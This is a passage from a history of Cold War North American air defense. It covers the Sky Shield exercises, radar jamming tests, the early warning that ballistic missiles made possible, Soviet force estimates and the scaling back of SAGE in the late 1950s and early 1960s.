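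Sky Shield I ran for six hours in the early morning of September 10, 1960. SAC sent 310 B-47 and B-52 bombers, some flying high and some low. About 360 interceptors made 1,129 flights against them, and the pilots tried to engage a bomber on 730 of those flights. Missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, 52 with BOMARC and the rest with Nike missiles.

Sky Shield II lasted twelve hours in October 1961 and involved about 50 percent more flights than its predecessor. B-47s came in low, scattering chaff, metal-coated strips that reflect radar waves. B-52s flew south across Canada at 35,000 to 42,000 feet, and eight British Vulcan bombers flew above them at 56,000 feet. A fighter intercepted the first Vulcan near Labrador, but the others crossed eastern Canada without being intercepted and landed in Newfoundland. One B-52 disappeared over the Atlantic with its crew of eight.

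The Sky Shield III exercise in September 1962 used 319 light jets to represent civil aircraft in the air when an attack began. Controllers had all of them on the ground within 72 minutes.

Kuter refused to give the press a score. He said that Sky Shield was "by no means, a contest between offensive and defensive forces" and that its purpose was to train people to use the system. NORAD did measure the results and presented them to the chiefs of staff in a secret report.

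Nearly half the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar initially detected, 40 percent later eluded tracking by changing altitude or the size or shape of their formation. If both rates applied to low-flying bombers, the defenders could have kept track of only about three in ten. SAGE tracked less than a third of the total mileage flown within radar coverage. Groups of up to four aircraft also got through the DEW Line at 35,000 to 40,000 feet, where its radars worked best.

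### Where the one-quarter figure comes from

Histories of SAGE often repeat that the defenders would have intercepted only about a quarter of the bombers. The figure comes from the Smithsonian article, which first appeared in early 2002 and drew on results that had mostly been secret until 1997. It concludes that if the Sky Shield bombers had been Soviet, the defenders would have intercepted "no more than one-fourth." It does not say which of the three exercises the figure covers or whether it includes the simulated missile engagements.

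The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, a web page by an Air National Guard unit, applies the figure to the second exercise. It says the defenders intercepted and defeated about 25 percent of the attackers, which turns an upper limit for the series into a result for a single day. The figure also doesn't measure SAGE alone, since interceptions depended on the radars, the pilots and their weapons too.

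The exercises left out simulated nuclear explosions and other battle damage, and safety rules restricted how everyone could fly. Kuter said these limits distorted many of the results. The figure of one quarter therefore roughly indicates how the defense performed under peacetime rules, but it can't precisely predict how the defense would have performed in a war.

Even so, the result is poor. If it also applied to Sky Shield I, at least 232 of the 310 bombers got through, even though the fighter pilots had made more than two attempts per bomber. The new defenses apparently stopped no more than the two or three bombers in ten that Vandenberg had led the public to expect a decade earlier, but they faced jets with jammers rather than the Tu-4.

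### Jamming and the SAGE/Missile Master tests

A jammer's noise has an advantage over the radar echo it drowns out. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's noise travels only one way and weakens with the square. The strength of the noise compared with the echo is therefore

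J/S = k × (Pⱼ/Pᵣ) × R²

where Pⱼ is the jammer's power, Pᵣ is the radar's power, R is the distance between them, and k depends on the equipment and the size of the aircraft.

As the bomber approaches, its echo grows stronger relative to the jamming noise. The distance at which the radar can pick out the echo is called the burn-through range. This range grows only with the square root of the radar's power, so doubling the range takes four times the power. NORAD, in a 1963 history of its efforts against jamming, describes an improvement that raised the average power of a Nike tracking radar tenfold. If nothing else changed, the burn-through range would have grown to about 3.2 times its earlier value.

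Until the mid-1950s, radar crews had a slight advantage over jammers. Some radars could switch among five frequencies, and a mechanically tuned jammer had to be retuned after each switch. A new electronic tube, the carcinotron, could be tuned much faster and over a wider range. In October 1956 and January 1957, SAC bombers with new jammers and chaff flew through the Air Force's three air defense regions. They completely jammed radars and virtually ended interceptions guided closely from the ground.

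Engineers found remedies that worked in tests in late 1958, but the Air Force was slow to fund and install them. By the end of 1962, it had modified 25 of the 135 height-finding radars in the program and none of the 124 small radars that filled gaps at low altitude. Training was also poor. In March 1959, Partridge told the Air Force chief of staff that, with the training then available, the defenses could achieve at most half their effectiveness in an emergency. This was a commander's judgment rather than a measurement, and he was asking for more aircraft to train against.

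The best evidence on how jamming affected SAGE comes from the SAGE/Missile Master tests, which examined how well SAGE worked with the Army's control system for antiaircraft missiles. The third phase, Deep River, ran in 1961 and 1962 in the region covering the northeastern United States. SAC flew twelve missions of 30 to 40 aircraft each. On some missions the aircrews used spot jamming, which concentrates power on one frequency, or swept the noise across several. On others they used carcinotrons for barrage jamming, which covers a wide band at once and leaves radar operators few clear frequencies.

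NORAD reported how well SAGE could follow a moderate-sized force of bombers at high altitude:

| Conditions | SAGE's surveillance |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 percent effective |
| Moderate spot or sweep jamming, with chaff | Slightly impaired, with chaff a major cause |
| Carcinotron barrage jamming | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming, with sophisticated maneuvers | Further degraded |

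The first result shows that the basic design worked, since the computer could combine the radar reports and follow 30 or 40 high-flying bombers when nobody interfered. But Deep River tested surveillance, which is only the start of an interception, and "slightly" and "seriously" cannot be converted into numbers of bombers.

Chaff, clouds of metal strips, caused more trouble in Sky Shield than in Deep River. NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming, but the chaff disrupted SAGE so badly that crews had to track aircraft by hand. They could not make out the bombers until the planes were well past the point where they could have released their weapons.

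A Soviet attack might have used heavier jamming than either test did. NORAD estimated that each heavy Soviet bomber would carry 500 pounds of chaff and 3,000 pounds of electronic jamming equipment. SAC's jammers were designed for use against Soviet radars, and many of their frequencies did not match those of the North American defenses.

The radio links to the interceptors were also vulnerable to jamming. The Air Force planned to protect them with powerful directional antennas costing about $23 million, but the Secretary of Defense put the order on hold in August 1961 and the program ended. NORAD warned that without the antennas it could not be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

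### Flying low and overloading the defense

In Sky Shield, any altitude below 5,000 feet counted as low. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar with its antenna 30 m above level ground can detect a bomber at 5,000 feet from about 183 km away. At 1,000 feet, the altitude to which one group of B-52s descended over the Atlantic, the distance is about 95 km. Controllers would therefore have about six minutes less warning of a jet flying at 900 km/h. NORAD acknowledged that a real enemy would fly lower than the exercise bombers did, so the low-altitude results probably overstated how well the defense would have performed.

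An attacker can also overload a defense that works well against a few aircraft. Suppose the defenders can make 80 interception attempts before the bombers reach their targets, and half succeed. They stop 40 bombers whether 100 or 200 attack, so doubling the raid from 100 to 200 cuts the share stopped from 40 percent to 20. The leakage formula does not account for this because it uses the same p for a raid of any size.

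Decoys exploit the same weakness. If the attacker sends 100 bombers with 100 decoys that look the same on radar, the defenders waste about half their attempts on decoys and stop only 20 bombers. Deep River tested jamming, chaff and maneuvers but not decoys, so it did not measure how well SAGE would have coped with them.

Jamming can overload the tracking system too. A radar that cannot measure the distance to a jammer can still measure its direction, and two radars can locate the jammer where their lines of bearing cross. But with 30 jammers, the lines from two radars can cross at up to 900 points, and only 30 of these are aircraft. The system has to rule out the rest, either with a third radar or by watching which points move like aircraft.

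According to the Smithsonian article, a SAGE center could track 400 aircraft at once. Sky Shield I involved about 670 bombers and interceptors, but they were spread over a continent and many centers, so a shortage of computer capacity probably does not explain the poor results. The operators' workload limited the system more, because chaff forced them back to the hand tracking that SAGE was supposed to replace.

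### What the defenders could reply

In a real attack, the defenders might have destroyed some of the bombers that escaped in the exercises, which never let them use their weapons. The F-89J interceptor carried the Genie, an unguided rocket with a nuclear warhead, which did not need to hit a bomber to destroy it. Pilots could not fire one over Canada in peacetime, and flight-safety rules limited how they could maneuver.

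But a warhead was useless against a bomber the defenders never found, and much of the failure in Sky Shield came in detection and tracking. The weapons also had limits. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line*, a former F-89 pilot recalls trying to intercept a B-52 at 46,000 feet. He had to climb almost straight up, and once he was in position to fire, his aircraft began to slide backward. A U.S. Air Force evaluation found that the service had no target drones that could test BOMARC at the altitudes and speeds it was designed for, so the simulated BOMARC engagements assumed a performance that nobody had fully tested.

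Peacetime rules helped the defenders in other ways. The defenders knew the date in advance, had more than a thousand crews on full alert for Sky Shield II, and had no airliners to confuse with bombers. The remote radar stations survived every simulated ground attack. In a war, nuclear explosions could have destroyed radars and cut telephone lines. Because the rules distorted the results in both directions, they don't justify assuming that the true figure was much higher than a quarter.

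Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, offers better evidence for the defense. He argues that the exercises exposed weaknesses in SAC's own tactics, which still relied on high-altitude formations like those of the Second World War. SAC responded by sending bombers in singly at low altitude, strengthening their airframes and canceling planned high-altitude bombers. If Johnson is right, the defense was dangerous enough at high altitude to make SAC change its methods.

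Supporters of air defense also argued that it could deter an attack without being nearly perfect, because even moderate losses would complicate the enemy's plans. Suppose an attacker wants at least a 90 percent chance that one bomber reaches each target. With no defense, and ignoring breakdowns, one bomber per target is enough. If the defense stops a quarter of the bombers, the attacker needs two per target, and if it stops three-quarters, about nine. With 200 bombers, roughly the number NORAD expected in a first attack, the attacker could cover 200 targets if there were no defense, 100 if the defense stopped a quarter of the bombers, and 22 if it stopped three-quarters.

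By this measure, even the Sky Shield result would have halved the number of targets the attacker could count on hitting. That might not have deterred him, since losing 100 cities instead of 200 would still have been a catastrophe for the United States. His decision would also have depended on what he believed about the defenses, and the Defense Department kept the Sky Shield results secret.

MIT's *Defense of North America* (1955), the report of a military study group, made a similar argument about ships and submarines carrying nuclear weapons. It suggested that even a fairly low chance of detection might deter such an attack, but warned that better air defense would encourage an enemy to attack by sea instead. SAC's response to Sky Shield is a reason for similar caution. When its bombers proved vulnerable at high altitude, SAC looked for another way through the defenses, and a Soviet commander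 could have done the same.

The case for warning is stronger, because warning did not depend on shooting anything down. According to Air & Space Magazine, SAC compared air defense to boxing, in which the United States would take a few punches and then knock the other side out with its own bombers. For that to work, the bombers had to take off before their bases were hit. Air Force Magazine (1961) reported that a third of SAC's combat-ready strike force could go to war within 15 minutes. A jet bomber would have taken nearly two and a half hours to fly from the DEW Line to the border, so the alert crews would have had ample time to take off even if a report took 15 minutes to reach the operations center, as in Project Red Sea.

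Warning of an attack was also easier than stopping it, because the defenders had to detect only one bomber to raise the alarm but had to stop all of them to save every city. If each of 20 bombers has a 50 percent chance of slipping past the radars, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is about one in a million. Jamming could hide the bombers' positions, but it would itself be a sign that something was wrong.

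A small raid is harder to detect. If four bombers each had the same 50 percent chance of slipping past, all four would do so one time in sixteen, and Sky Shield showed that groups of this size could get through. A few undetected bombers could have destroyed some SAC bases before the main force set off the alarm. They could hardly have destroyed them all, so the warning system had a good chance of saving much of the retaliatory force even if the interceptors failed to protect the cities.

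## How missiles changed the threat, and when

SAC's alert crews would have had hours to escape a bomber attack, but an ICBM would have reached the United States in about half an hour. The radar lines and interceptors were useless against it because it flew far too fast and too high.

### The path of a missile

An ICBM's engines burn for only the first few minutes. The warhead then coasts like a thrown stone until it falls back into the air. The lowest speed that will carry it to its target depends on φ, the angle between the launch site and the target as measured from the center of the earth. Ignoring the air and the earth's rotation,

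v = 7.9 × √(2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2)))

h = 3,186 × (sin(φ/2) + cos(φ/2) − 1)

where v is the launch speed in kilometers per second and h is the peak height in kilometers.

A target 10,000 km away is a quarter of the way around the earth, so φ is 90 degrees. The warhead must start at 7.2 km per second, or about 16,000 miles an hour. It climbs to about 1,320 km and lands after 32 minutes. A 1955 Air Force requirement, which Schaffel cites, allowed 33 to 46 minutes for a Soviet missile.

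A missile warhead aimed at a target at Chicago's latitude would cross the DEW Line at a height of about 1,060 km, while the line's search radars covered heights up to about 21 km. At that distance, three and a half times the radars' range, an object's echo would be about 150 times weaker than at the edge of the range, and a warhead reflects much less than a bomber. A stronger radar pointing upward would have helped very little. The warhead would reach its target nine minutes after crossing the line, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for a jet bomber.

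The weapons were no better suited to stopping ballistic missiles. F-89 pilots had struggled to attack a bomber at 46,000 feet (14 km). The Army's Nike Hercules missile could climb above 100,000 feet (30 km) and had destroyed targets flying faster than 2,000 miles an hour, according to *Peak Deployment*, a history of the Army's air defenses in the 1960s. A warhead coming in at eight times that speed would go from 30 km to the ground in about 11 seconds if the air did not slow it.

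A missile's path was easier to predict than a bomber's, because a coasting warhead of that period could not turn. Once a radar had measured the warhead's position and velocity, a computer could work out roughly where and when it would land.

### BMEWS and its fifteen minutes

The Air Force used this to build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, which had radar sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales Moor in England. Histories differ on some of the opening dates. Schaffel says Thule opened on December 31, 1960, and Fylingdales on September 15, 1963, while Wainstein and colleagues give September 1960 and January 1964. Both say Clear opened in June 1961.

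The detection antennas were about the size of a football field standing on edge. They sent out two fans of radio waves, one above the other, that reached about 3,000 miles. A rising missile passed through both, and the two measurements helped the computer work out the missile's path. NORAD and SAC then received a rough count of the warheads and an approximate time and place of impact. The radar could not detect a missile until it climbed above the horizon, so about half of its flight was over by the time the warning arrived. Wainstein and colleagues put the minimum warning at close to 15 minutes.

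Fifteen minutes of warning was enough to save many of SAC's bombers, though with little time to spare. In the early 1960s SAC kept half its B-52s on 15-minute alert. It could launch the whole alert force in as little as 11 minutes, but few bombers took off in the first minutes. Only 14 percent of the alert bombers could be in the air within eight minutes at SAC's normal readiness, and 43 percent at a higher state of readiness. If commanders had spent seven of their 15 minutes checking the warning and deciding what to do, most of the alert force could still have been on the ground when the warheads arrived.

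Commanders could launch bombers on a doubtful warning because they could call them back. They could also use the warning time to prepare missiles, but they couldn't recall a missile after launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) therefore protected the bombers more than any other part of the American force.

It did nothing to stop the warheads. The Army was developing an antimissile weapon, Nike Zeus, but in 1959 Richard Horner, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, told a congressional committee that no such defense was likely to work. He thought the money would be better spent on offensive missiles. The Air Force was competing with the Army for both the money and the mission, so he had a stake in the matter. Still, in April 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, put off producing Nike Zeus.

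An attacker could also avoid the BMEWS radars by firing missiles from submarines, sending long-range missiles by another route, or using a flatter trajectory. Jamming or attacking a radar site was less attractive because it might alert the Americans.

### From a test rocket to a missile force

On August 21, 1957, eight days after the Air Force took over the DEW Line, the Soviet Union successfully tested its R-7 missile over a long range. The same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4. Many Americans concluded that the country was already open to missile attack. Eisenhower, who had information from U-2 spy planes and from radars that tracked Soviet tests, was calmer. He said that the Soviet Union did not yet have the forces for an ICBM attack.

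He was right about the forces. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists the missiles, bombers and warheads on each side year by year. Its figures imply that the Soviet Union had no ICBMs in service at the end of 1959 and two at the end of 1960. The R-7, which NATO called the SS-6, was too large to be practical in large numbers. According to an American intelligence estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union deployed it at only four launchers. The SS-7, a later design, made up most of the force that followed.

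The table gives year-end figures. "Heavy bombers" means the Bison, a jet, and the Bear, a turboprop. The table leaves out smaller bombers that could reach North America only on one-way missions.

| Year | Soviet heavy bombers | Soviet ICBMs | SAGE | DEW Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | About 13 displayed | 0 | None working | Under construction |
| 1956 | 40 | 0 | None working | Western and central stations ready to occupy |
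| 1957 | 53 | 0 | None working | Open since August, with garbled messages |
| 1958 | 85 | 0 | First sector open since June | Most messages readable |
| 1959 | 105 | 0 | First combat center open | Extended to the Aleutians |
| 1960 | 121 | 2 | More sectors opening | In service |
| 1961 | 133 | 10 | Last United States center open | Extended to Greenland |
| 1962 | 138 | 36 | In service | In service |
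| 1963 | 150 | 99 | North Bay, Ontario, open | Reduced |
| 1964 | 173 | 191 | In service, with cuts | In service, reduced |
| 1965 | 163 | 281 | In service, with cuts | In service, reduced |

Norris and Cochran give the bomber figures from 1956 on. The missile figures are their total of Soviet strategic warheads minus their bomber and submarine weapons, assuming each of these early ICBMs carried one warhead. They took most of their data from United States government documents, not Soviet archives, and they call the Soviet numbers tentative. Schaffel counts 21 SAGE direction centers and three combat centers in the continental United States, while *Peak Deployment* gives a total of 22 SAGE installations.

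### The bombers and missiles that were not there

Americans at the time believed the Soviet Union had many more bombers than it did. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history, traces the first mistake to an air display in 1955. Ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons built by then. Three Bears appeared at another show that July. In 1957, analysts found evidence that the Soviet Union was learning to refuel bombers in flight.

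During the "bomber gap" scare of 1955 through 1957, American intelligence badly overestimated how fast Soviet factories were building heavy bombers. A 1954 estimate had forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. At the end of 1959 there were 50 Bisons and 55 Bears, so the earlier forecast was nearly right for the heavy bomber force as a whole. By 1958 analysts had better photographs and methods, and their estimates were close to the actual numbers.

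The U.S. intelligence agencies then also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In a National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960, they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

| What they counted | Estimate at the time | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bisons in 1955 | Up to 40 | About 10 |
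| Jet heavy bombers in mid-1959 | About 100 | 50 at the end of 1959 |
| ICBMs in mid-1961, as forecast in 1960 | 140 to 200 | 10 at the end of 1961 |
| ICBMs in mid-1964 | 205 to 235 | 191 at the end of 1964 |
| ICBMs in mid-1965 | 250 to 350 | 281 at the end of 1965 |

The estimate for mid-1964 included 20 to 25 launchers at the Soviet test range, which Norris and Cochran leave out. Without those launchers, the estimate is roughly 180 to 215, close to their later figure. But their figures also rest largely on American intelligence, so the agreement does not prove that either number is exact.

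Commanders sometimes used high bomber figures for longer. In 1960, when he was asking for more air defense, General Kuter thought the Soviet Union could put about 200 bombers over North America until at least 1970. Schaffel also puts the Soviet force in 1962 at about 200 bombers. Norris and Cochran, who leave out aircraft in storage, count no more than 173 in any year in the table. They also note that the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert, so a large surprise attack would have required preparations that American intelligence might have noticed.

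### Whether the system was obsolete when it was finished

The table shows that the DEW Line was not obsolete on completion, though critics have often said this of the whole system. When the line opened, the Soviet Union had about 50 heavy bombers and no missiles in service, and bombers remained the larger threat for several years. Even in December 1961, when the last SAGE center in the United States opened, the Soviet Union had about 13 heavy bombers for every ICBM.

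Soviet missiles did not outnumber heavy bombers until 1964. Each bomber could carry several weapons, so the bomber force could deliver more weapons than the missiles for a while longer. Norris and Cochran's figures imply that Soviet ICBMs carried 416 warheads at the end of 1966, when the bombers could carry 546 weapons. A year later the ICBMs were ahead, 818 to 576.

Missiles could make SAGE much less useful even if bombers outnumbered them. The direction centers were conspicuous concrete buildings, and McMullen points out in *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965* that a handful of missiles could cripple the defense against bombers. The buildings could withstand only five pounds per square inch of blast pressure. A one-megaton warhead exploding at a suitable height produces that pressure about 7 km away, so even an inaccurate missile could destroy a direction center.

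If Soviet planners had spread all their missiles evenly among the 21 direction centers and half had worked, the ten missiles of 1961 would have destroyed five centers on average, the 36 missiles of 1962 about 14, and the 99 missiles of 1963 about 20. The planners would also have wanted to hit SAC, but eight of the direction centers stood on or near SAC bomber bases or missile sites, so an attack on SAC might have destroyed those centers too.

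For about four years, from the opening of SAGE's first sector in mid-1958 to some time in 1962, the Soviet Union therefore had too few missiles to destroy most of the network before the bombers arrived. SAGE was incomplete for most of that time. Calling it "obsolete on completion" is only a slight exaggeration if the attack is mixed, with missiles striking first and bombers following hours later. Its performance against bombers alone was still what the exercises had shown.

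At about the same time, the DEW Line lost its most important purpose, which was to give the first warning of a Soviet attack. McNamara argued that in any deliberate attack the Soviet Union would fire its missiles first, which would reveal the attack long before the bombers arrived. He concluded that large parts of the radar and control network were "either obsolete or of marginal value."

His argument still allows the line some effect. To reach the American border just as the missiles landed, Soviet jet bombers would have had to cross the DEW Line nearly two hours before anyone launched a missile, which would have given SAC plenty of warning. The line therefore forced the attacker to hold his bombers back and send them in after the missiles. Wainstein and colleagues estimate that this could delay the bombers by three or four hours. The delay gave the defenders more time to prepare, but they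 would have had to use it after a missile attack, with whatever radars, telephone lines and airfields they still had.

### The missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was preparing to base shorter-range missiles in Cuba. At the time the Soviet Union had 44 ICBMs and 155 heavy bombers, according to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary based on books by the historian Raymond Garthoff and by McNamara. The United States had 156 ICBMs, 144 missiles on submarines and 1,300 strategic bombers. The summary lists about 300 Soviet warheads and more than 6,000 American ones. Norris and Cochran put the Soviet total at nearly 500 by the end of the year.

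Missiles in Cuba offered the Soviet Union a quick way to narrow the gap. According to the same summary, they would have doubled the Soviet missile force and in theory allowed it to destroy 80 to 85 percent of American strategic weapons in a first strike. The United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union with its remaining weapons.

Missiles from Cuba would also have come from the south, while the BMEWS radars faced north and most of the radars, fighters and antiaircraft missiles were positioned to meet bombers from the Arctic. By the same method as before, a missile fired 2,000 km, a little farther than from Havana to Washington, would land in about 12 minutes. Within days the United States moved radars, fighters and Army missile units to the south, where they could meet Cuban-based aircraft. None of these could have stopped a ballistic missile, so the only defense was to keep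 the missiles from becoming operational, which Kennedy did through a naval blockade and negotiation.

At the time of the crisis, missiles were already dangerous enough to bring the two countries close to war, but bombers still made up the larger part of the Soviet intercontinental force. SAGE and the DEW Line were therefore still useful that month, but mainly against bombers, which had not caused the crisis. Afterward, the Soviet Union built missiles much faster. According to *Peak Deployment*, it had 340 ICBMs in October 1966 and 1,060 in 1969.

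American analysts, who had earlier predicted too many Soviet missiles, did not foresee this increase. In March 1963 they wrote that they had no evidence the Soviet Union was trying even to match the number of American intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*. The evidence at the time supported them, as a 1964 CIA estimate notes that several Soviet missile programs had ended in 1962 and 1963 and that growth had paused.

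### Whether anyone could have foreseen the change

Several people foresaw the missile threat, and some predicted its timing accurately. In December 1953, just before the government ordered SAGE and the DEW Line, RAND analysts predicted that Soviet missiles would "make obsolete nearly the entire air defense system," leaving it useful only against whatever bombers remained. Schaffel reports that they expected a real missile threat by 1960, the year the first Soviet ICBMs went into service.

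RAND thought bombers would remain dangerous for years, and it did not recommend canceling the defenses against them. It advised only against starting another major weapon system purely to fight bombers. It also assumed, wrongly, that parts of the new system such as SAGE would be useful against missiles, which would have made the investment much safer.

American officials could also judge the missile threat from their own program. In February 1954, the month Eisenhower approved the DEW Line, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to speed up work on an ICBM, since hydrogen bombs were becoming light enough for a rocket to carry. The Air Force soon gave its Atlas missile top priority. A year later, a panel on surprise attack led by James Killian of MIT recommended giving the ICBM the highest national priority, and Eisenhower agreed in September 1955. The first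 Atlas went on alert on October 31, 1959.

The Atlas therefore took 68 months from the von Neumann report, while SAGE took 95 months from its approval to its last center in the United States. Nobody knew either figure in 1954, and a Soviet missile program might have gone faster or slower than the American one. But a planner who believed the United States could have an ICBM by about 1960 had good reason to think the Soviet Union might have one too.

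The warnings became more specific as construction went on. In June 1955 the Air Force wrote a requirement for three northern radar sites to detect ICBMs, but the Defense Department showed little interest. In March 1956 the CIA estimated that a major Soviet missile threat would emerge around mid-1959. It still thought Soviet leaders would rely mainly on bombers until then, but warned that they might decide to concentrate on missiles. The same year the Continental Air Defense Command, NORAD's American predecessor, told the chiefs of staff that the existing system could not counter ballistic missiles.

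After Sputnik the Air Force resubmitted its plan for missile warning radars almost unchanged and quickly got approval. The delay did less harm than it might have because the first BMEWS site opened in 1960, when the Soviet Union had only its first two ICBMs.

The case for building in 1954 was that the bomber threat was expected first and the missile threat was uncertain. A defense that worked for only five years could still be worth having if an attack was most likely in those years. This case was weaker by the end of 1956, when the Air Force was arguing about how fast to produce SAGE computers, because two warnings about missiles had arrived that year and SAGE was running late. An officer who wanted to test the first three sectors before buying the rest could have argued that each year of delay would also bring better information about Soviet missiles. But each year of delay also shortened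 how long a finished SAGE would be useful, so going slowly made sense only if the Air Force was prepared to build a smaller system in the end.

The intelligence agencies acknowledged in an estimate of Soviet developments for 1960 to 1965, reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, that forecasts for five years ahead were "subject to some very severe limitations." The broad change from bombers to missiles was foreseeable, but it was much harder to predict how fast it would happen, and therefore how long the defenses would be useful.

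### Whether the defenses pushed the Soviet Union toward missiles

The defenses may have caused their own obsolescence. If Soviet planners expected SAGE to shoot down their bombers, they had a reason to build missiles that it couldn't stop. The March 1956 estimate allowed for this possibility, listing changes in the quality of American defenses among the things that would affect how many delivery vehicles, and of what types, the Soviet Union would want. But the estimate was an American guess about Soviet thinking.

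The Soviet Union began developing intercontinental missiles before Eisenhower approved either SAGE or the DEW Line. The work started under Stalin, who died in March 1953. According to the CIA's history, the Soviet air force had never shown much interest in heavy bombers and apparently never considered the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on ICBMs.

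In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly called the bomber obsolete because missiles could do its work more efficiently and lethally, as Schaffel reports. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet that a future war would begin with missile attacks deep inside a country, and that nuclear weapons and missiles should replace many traditional forces. Both statements were about what missiles could do, and would have made sense even if North America had had no fighters. They were also propaganda, so they do not show what he or his generals privately thought. Schaffel notes that the generals had less faith in missiles than he did.

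A strong air defense did not by itself make an opponent give up bombers. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 550,000 people in air defense, more than four times as many as the United States, but the U.S. Strategic Air Command kept its bombers and changed their tactics while it added missiles.

Air defenses might still have influenced how many bombers the Soviet Union bought after it had developed a missile. If the defenders stopped a quarter of the bombers, the attacker would need a third more to get the same number through, and if they stopped half, he would need twice as many. Soviet planners did not know the secret Sky Shield results and may have feared heavier losses than those exercises implied. With a limited budget for intercontinental weapons, they could have chosen missiles partly for this reason. The bomber force leveled off at about 160 in the mid-1960s while the missile force kept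 growing, which fits this explanation but fits equally well with Khrushchev's simpler view that missiles were the better weapon.

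## What was cancelled, closed, kept and reused

In early 1958 the Air Defense Command was about to open the first SAGE sector, and it already had to plan for an attack in which missiles destroyed the exposed direction centers before any bomber arrived. Neighboring centers could cover part of a lost center's sector, but a few more missiles could destroy them too. Interceptor pilots would then have nobody to guide them to the bombers that followed.

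### Burying the centers

In the spring of 1958, IBM announced a computer built with transistors. It would take up much less room than the vacuum-tube AN/FSQ-7, so it could go underground, and IBM claimed it would be seven times as fast. General Roy Lynn, the command's vice commander, thought the idea deserved study but still preferred to put small computers at groups of radar stations, where crews could run the local battle after SAGE stopped working. According to McMullen, enthusiasm for the new machine grew quickly after IBM's claim about speed.

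In November 1958 the planners proposed ten Super Combat Centers, nine in the United States and one in Canada. Each would oversee an area about 1,000 miles square with two to four ordinary direction centers, and its staff could take over the work of all of them. The buried buildings would withstand a blast pressure of at least 100 pounds per square inch, compared with five for the existing centers. The planners estimated that SAGE with the buried centers would cost $2.467 billion through fiscal year 1964, $272 million more than without them.

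A standard formula shows what the extra concrete would have bought. If a warhead destroys a building within a distance r, and half of all missiles land within a distance c of their target, the chance that one working missile destroys the building is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

The table applies this to a one-megaton warhead. The distances are approximate, and c is assumed to be 3 km for an early ICBM and 0.5 km for a much later one.

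| Strength of building | Distance at which it is destroyed | Chance with c = 3 km | Chance with c = 0.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pounds per square inch | 7 km | 98% | Practically certain |
| 100 pounds | 1.1 km | 9% | 97% |
| 200 pounds | 0.8 km | 5% | 83% |

Burying the centers would have protected them well against the missiles of 1963, but less well as missiles became more accurate. It would not have protected the radars or many of the telephone lines, which stayed above ground.

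The Air Force approved the idea in February 1959, but the Army's engineers could not promise to finish the buildings on time, and the agencies disagreed about how strong to make them. On June 19 the Air Defense Command published a new plan that raised the minimum strength to 200 pounds. The same day, the Defense Department issued a master plan for air defense that cut the number of Super Combat Centers from ten to seven.

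### The master plan of 1959

The master plan came out of a dispute over funding. Congress saw BOMARC and the Army's Nike as two ways to do the same job, although BOMARC could cover a region and Nike only a small area. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, admitted he had been unable to decide how to divide the funds and suggested that Congress "hold our feet to the fire." A Senate committee recommended spending nothing more on Nike, while a House group recommended the same for BOMARC.

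The chiefs of staff could not agree either, so McElroy's civilian staff wrote the plan. They kept both weapons but reduced BOMARC from 31 squadrons to 18. They also hoped to save $1.3 billion on SAGE by building a cheaper version in the central and south-central states.

The plan to build underground Super Combat Centers for SAGE lasted nine months. In February 1960 a Defense Department study recommended leaving all of SAGE above ground because burying it cost too much. The Air Defense Command and NORAD replied that the above-ground system would cost more, although the command's own plan had found 15 months earlier that it would cost less. On March 30 the Air Force cancelled every Super Combat Center, for an expected saving of $132 million.

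General Howell Estes, who had led the Air Force's review, told Congress that he had not asked the Air Defense Command for detailed ideas because he knew it would disagree about reductions. The same review cut BOMARC to ten sites, including two in Canada. The Soviet missile threat was only part of the reason, since every test launch of the longer-range BOMARC B had failed by then. The first success came two weeks later, on the eighth launch.

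The plan to bury the centers was a response to Soviet missiles, but it competed for money with American missiles. By 1960, McMullen writes, the Air Force's most immediate need was to improve its own ICBMs and deploy more of them.

### How 46 centers became 22

Histories give different totals for SAGE direction centers because the program kept shrinking. The Air Defense Command planned 46 centers in January 1954. The Air Force later reduced the program from 36 centers to 29, and in March 1958 it told Congress that this had helped cut the expected telephone bill. The June 1959 plan for the Super Combat Centers covered 27 sectors. By the end of 1960 the goal was 22 centers, and the 22nd opened at Sioux City, Iowa, in December 1961.

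Some accounts say the Air Force planned 32. That figure falls between 36 and 29, so it may come from an intermediate version of the program. The reductions from 46 to 29 came before anyone had a plan to protect SAGE from missiles, and cost explains them better than the missile threat does. Missiles probably mattered more in the later reduction to 22.

### A smaller SAGE behind the big one

With burial ruled out, the planners tried to spread control over many small sites in a new network called Back-Up Interceptor Control (BUIC). It was close to what Lynn had wanted in 1958, but the Air Force and NORAD needed several rounds of planning to agree on what it should do. One version included a site at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, which the Air Force pointed out had little chance of surviving.

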